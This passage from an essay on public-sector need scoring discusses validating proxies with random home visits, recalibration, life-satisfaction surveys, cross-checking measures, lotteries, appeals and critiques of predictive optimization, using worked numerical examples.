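Filling those gaps requires finding people who never contacted the service. The council could draw a random sample from a list of all addresses and send nurses to examine people, or interviewers to ask how they manage. The results can reveal label bias and unrecorded needs.

Visiting residents at random is expensive because most of them will not be in need. If 10% of residents are in need, a thousand visits would find about 100 of them. If the score had missed 60 of those, the estimated exclusion error would be 60%, with a standard error of about 5 points. At £100 a visit, this would cost £100,000, and halving the standard error would take 4,000 visits, costing £400,000. The council can save money by concentrating visits on the scores it is least sure about, as long as it weights each person visited by the number of residents they represent.

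Refusals are a more serious problem, because people in trouble may be the least likely to agree to a visit. If 20% of people refuse and 10% of the rest are in need, the true share in need could be from 8% to 28%, depending on how many of those who refused are in need. Repeat visits and payment for taking part would narrow the range. Some services can't use home visits at all. In child protection, for example, an unannounced visit from a social worker is itself an investigation, so an agency would do better to use anonymous surveys or hospital injury records.

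The council can also use the results to recalibrate the score. Suppose nurses visit people who score about 40% and find that 42% of those who often see a doctor are in need, compared with 70% of those who rarely do. The council can replace the 40% score with the figure for each group. If the cut-off is 60%, people who rarely see a doctor would now qualify. If the 70% figure came from only 50 visits, its standard error would be over 6 percentage points, so the council should check it before relying on it.

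Correcting an average takes less data:

corrected average = average score of all residents + average of (measured need − score) in the sample

If scores average 12% and need in the sample averages 3 points higher than the scores, the corrected figure is 15%. That is enough to set a budget, but it doesn't show which residents the score has missed. Neither correction can distinguish between people with identical records.

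Nurses' visits to a sample of people before launch can't detect changes that the score later causes, so the council would have to repeat them. The repeat visits would have to include some people with the very highest scores, because heavy-tailed errors are concentrated there.

Agencies can sometimes correct a proxy without visiting anyone. They can use duplicate calls to a hotline to estimate how often people report problems. In the case of the US health algorithm, the developers already had the diagnoses they needed to change what it predicted, and this change greatly reduced its bias.

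### Asking people how their lives are going

A nurse can establish that a man can't climb his stairs, but not how he feels about his life. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Their answers are close to what Bradshaw called felt need, although the question doesn't ask about any particular service.

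The Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on appraising policies, has had a supplement on wellbeing since 2021. The supplement uses a unit called the WELLBY, a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year. A befriending scheme that raised the satisfaction of 200 lonely people by half a point for two years would produce 200 WELLBYs, as would a new park that raised the satisfaction of 10,000 people by 0.02 points for a year. Surveying participants' life satisfaction can reveal when a programme improves its own figures without improving anyone's life, provided that a comparable group goes without the programme.

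Analysts who add up people's answers assume that a point means the same to everybody. One person's 6 may describe the same life as another's 8, and people who have been poor for decades may have learned to expect little and call themselves satisfied. Analysts can avoid some of this problem by comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones, as researchers did with helpline calls. They can also ask everyone to rate the same fictional person. If one respondent gives her 7 and another gives her 5, the two respondents probably use the scale differently, although people may judge their own lives by different standards from the ones they apply to her.

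Researchers also dispute whether the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while half of another town answers 3 and half answers 8. The first town has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But if each step above 6 is worth two ordinary steps, an 8 is worth 10, and the second town has the higher average at 6.5. Analysts cannot tell from the answers alone how large the steps are. Defenders can reply that treating the steps as roughly equal is a reasonable working assumption, and that many comparisons have the same result under any plausible spacing. Analysts can check this by trying several spacings, just as an agency can try several values of d.

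The survey works partly because nobody gains much from a particular answer. If a council's funding depended on its residents' average, staff could urge people to answer 9, or hold a street party the week before the interviews. They could also do less for people in hostels and care homes, whom household surveys usually leave out. An independent body should therefore choose the sample and keep it secret, and the results should not decide any single office's budget. Even in appraisal, a department that needs many WELLBYs to win funding has a reason to pick the most optimistic study.

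Individual answers are also a poor way to choose who gets help. A person's answer may change with her mood, and once she knows that low answers bring benefits, she has a reason to give one.

### Whether proxies can correct one another

A sceptic might object that each of these remedies replaces one proxy with another. A nurse's finding is itself a measurement, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out how such human judgements go wrong. They studied people labelling data for machine learning, and they divide the error into three parts:

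error = difficulty of the case + the assessor's usual tendency + the circumstances of the day

A nurse's assessment of need may be wrong because the resident's condition is hard for anyone to judge, because she is stricter than her colleagues, or because she is tired that day. Sending a second nurse to some of the homes shows how much the nurses differ in strictness, and sending the same nurse twice shows how much her own judgement varies. Neither check helps if every nurse misjudges a case in the same way. Chew and colleagues add that some disagreement isn't error, because people can hold different but reasonable views of the right answer. For example, two nurses who disagree about whether a lonely but healthy man needs help may have different ideas of need.

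The objection would be decisive if all proxies made the same mistakes. When their errors are unrelated to need and to each other, three imperfect measures can reveal how good each one is. Write r(A,B) for the correlation between measures A and B. Then:

(correlation of A with need)² = r(A,B) × r(A,C) ÷ r(B,C)

Let A be the council's score, B a nurse's assessment and C the resident's own account. If the score correlates at 0.4 with the nurse's assessment and 0.3 with the resident's account, and the assessment and the account correlate at 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.2. The score's correlation with need is the square root of this, about 0.45, although nobody has observed need.

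If the nurse reads the score before her visit, her assessment will probably drift towards it, and the formula will make the score look more accurate than it is. If she relies on what the resident tells her, the score will look less accurate than it is. The council should therefore withhold the score from the nurse and have someone else interview the resident. No calculation can find an error that all three measures share, such as missing an illness that nobody, including the resident, has noticed.

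### Bands, lotteries and appeals

If an agency has tested its score and still doesn't trust small differences in it, it can sort people into broad bands, such as urgent, moderate and low, and treat everyone in a band alike. When a band has more people than places, the agency can choose among them by lottery. *Smart Lotteries in School Choice* (2026) describes university courses in Munich and Budapest that rank students by broad category and then draw lots.

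*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) defends lotteries on grounds of fairness. It builds on the philosopher John Broome's argument that when several people have a claim to something only one can have, giving each a chance partly respects every claim. Stronger claims should get better chances. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that it would be very unfair if someone with a trivial claim won against someone with an overwhelming one. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, in which the strongest cases get places automatically and only cases near the cut-off enter the draw.

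They tested this on records of Swiss jobseekers from 2003, with places for a quarter of them. Strict ranking gave 63.3% of the places to people who were then unemployed for at least a year. The researchers then gave half the places to the top eighth of the ranking and drew lots for the other half among the next quarter. This lowered the figure by only 0.8%. The loss was small partly because the model was not very accurate. Of all the jobseekers, 44% were unemployed for at least a year, so random selection would have given them about 44% of the places. The researchers measured the loss with the model's own label, so the loss in actual need could be larger or smaller.

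Lotteries also help when several agencies use similar scores. If three agencies each help the same top quarter, 75% of people get nothing from any of them. If each ran a separate lottery open to everyone, that figure would fall to 42%. A partial lottery would have a smaller effect.

The design of the lottery matters. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) examine the three-band lotteries that many research funders use, which accept the top band, reject the bottom one and give everyone in the middle the same chance. They found that changing one reviewer's score by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points, because it could move her into another band. They propose a chance that rises steadily with the score. For example:

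chance of a place = (score − 60) ÷ 20, for scores from 60 to 80

Anyone scoring below 60 has no chance of a place, anyone scoring above 80 is certain of one, and each point in between adds 5 percentage points to the chance. The agency sets the two cutoffs so that the chances add up to the number of places.

A gentle slope also weakens the incentive to manipulate a score. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) models applicants who can inflate their scores at a cost. Suppose each false point costs an applicant a tenth of what a place is worth to her. With a strict cut-off at 70, someone with an honest 65 would cheat, because five false points would guarantee her a place for half its value. On the slope above, she would not cheat, because each false point would raise her chance by only 5 percentage points, which is worth less than the point costs. Under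 a three-band lottery with a 50% chance between 60 and 80, someone with an honest 57 would still cheat, because three false points would raise her chance from zero to 50%.

Li and Qiu prove that in large programmes with places for a sizable share of applicants, the best rule under their assumptions includes some random selection near the cut-off. This randomness also helps honest applicants just above the cut-off, who no longer have to exaggerate to stay ahead. But their model assumes that everyone finds it equally hard to gain false points. Where this difficulty varies a lot, programmes may also need manipulation-resistant scoring of the kind researchers tested in Kenya.

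Random choice can also protect an agency that is choosing among plans instead of people. Suppose software ranks 10,000 possible budgets and, because of an error, gives the top score to one that would cause a disaster. An optimiser is certain to choose that budget, but an agency that picks at random from the best 1,000 has only a one in 1,000 chance of choosing it. More generally, picking at random from the top tenth makes any plan at most ten times as likely to be chosen as picking at random from all the plans, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great. This limit gives little protection if ordinary plans are already dangerous, and the agency loses some of the benefit when the top plan really is the best.

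Lotteries don't suit every decision. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a court should judge each defendant on the evidence rather than by comparison with other defendants. The same reasoning applies when a child may be in danger. The agency should investigate every case above some level of risk and find the staff to do it.

An appeal can correct a mistake that doesn't show up in the statistics, such as a record that belongs to somebody else. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that a fair appeal requires an explanation, access to one's own data and details of the model, and someone who can change the result. None of the eight prediction systems they examined seemed to offer all of these. They also describe a Dutch welfare-fraud scandal that eventually led the government to resign. Officials had wrongly accused 30,000 parents,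 many of whom had no way to correct false data.

Appeals show only expressed need, so they miss people who never complain. If only confident people appeal, correcting their cases could widen the gap between them and everyone else. An agency should therefore also review the cases of a random sample of people who didn't appeal.

### Whether to abandon prediction

Wang and colleagues think better testing often isn't enough. They make seven objections to "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about her based on the prediction. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the label may not match the goal, and the training data may not match the people the system is used on. Social outcomes are hard to predict, accuracy differs between groups, proper appeals use up the promised savings, and people change their behaviour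 to suit the score.

Wang and colleagues checked these seven objections against eight systems, including the Allegheny tool and Optum's health-cost software, and found at least some evidence for each objection in every case. Much of that evidence is partial or circumstantial, including all of the evidence on Velogica, a life-insurance tool. They blame this partly on companies' secrecy. Secrecy is a reason to demand more information, but it doesn't prove that a particular system fails.

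Their conclusion is milder than the title suggests. They want everyone to treat such systems as illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, and offer 27 questions for the developer to answer. The standard should be higher where stakes are high, where people have no choice about taking part, or where the decision imposes a burden instead of offering help. By that reasoning, a score used to trigger child-protection investigations needs a much stronger defence than one used to offer free heart screening. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, by Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), recommends asking similar questions before anyone builds the system, when it is easiest to abandon.

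Institutions sometimes reject a score. A US proposal would have allocated donated kidneys by how many years each patient was likely to gain from a transplant. The score ranked pairs of patients in the wrong order 32% of the time. It also favoured people whose kidneys failed when they were young, which would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys. According to Wang and colleagues, both problems contributed to the proposal's rejection.

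They suggest that a government could instead provide enough of the service that it no longer has to choose who receives it, or hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. It could also use broad categories, as the US did with the first Covid vaccines, when health workers and older people came early in the queue. The public could understand and debate the order, and people could estimate when their turn would come. The categories could also reflect reasons other than risk, such as what society owed to nurses.

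Written rules also use proxies for risk, such as age or working in a hospital, so a healthy 75-year-old could get a vaccine before a sick 50-year-old. Wang and colleagues accept that written rules have serious faults. Officials seldom state their goals precisely or test whether the rules meet them, and organised groups can lobby for a place near the front. Human judgement is costly, inconsistent and often biased. A caseworker who decides that a family "looks neglectful" is also using a proxy, one that is harder to audit than a model. In Allegheny County, the racial gap in investigations was wider before staff had the tool.

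Removing a model could therefore make decisions worse. Liu and colleagues describe New Jersey's decision in 2017 to replace judges' discretion over pretrial detention with a risk score. Pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. They warn that wider reforms often accompany such scores, so the score may explain only part of the fall. California's voters rejected a similar plan after campaigners raised concerns about inaccuracy and bias.

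Although every method uses proxies, there is still a case for making developers prove that theirs finds need better than the alternatives. A council could apply its model, a simple written rule and its caseworkers' judgement to the same random sample of residents, then send nurses to see which method found the most people in need for the same number of places. The comparison should include the cost of appeals and test whether the help works for the people each method selects. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning. If the council's rule is about as accurate as its model, the council should probably use the rule, because residents can check their own scores and argue about the weights.
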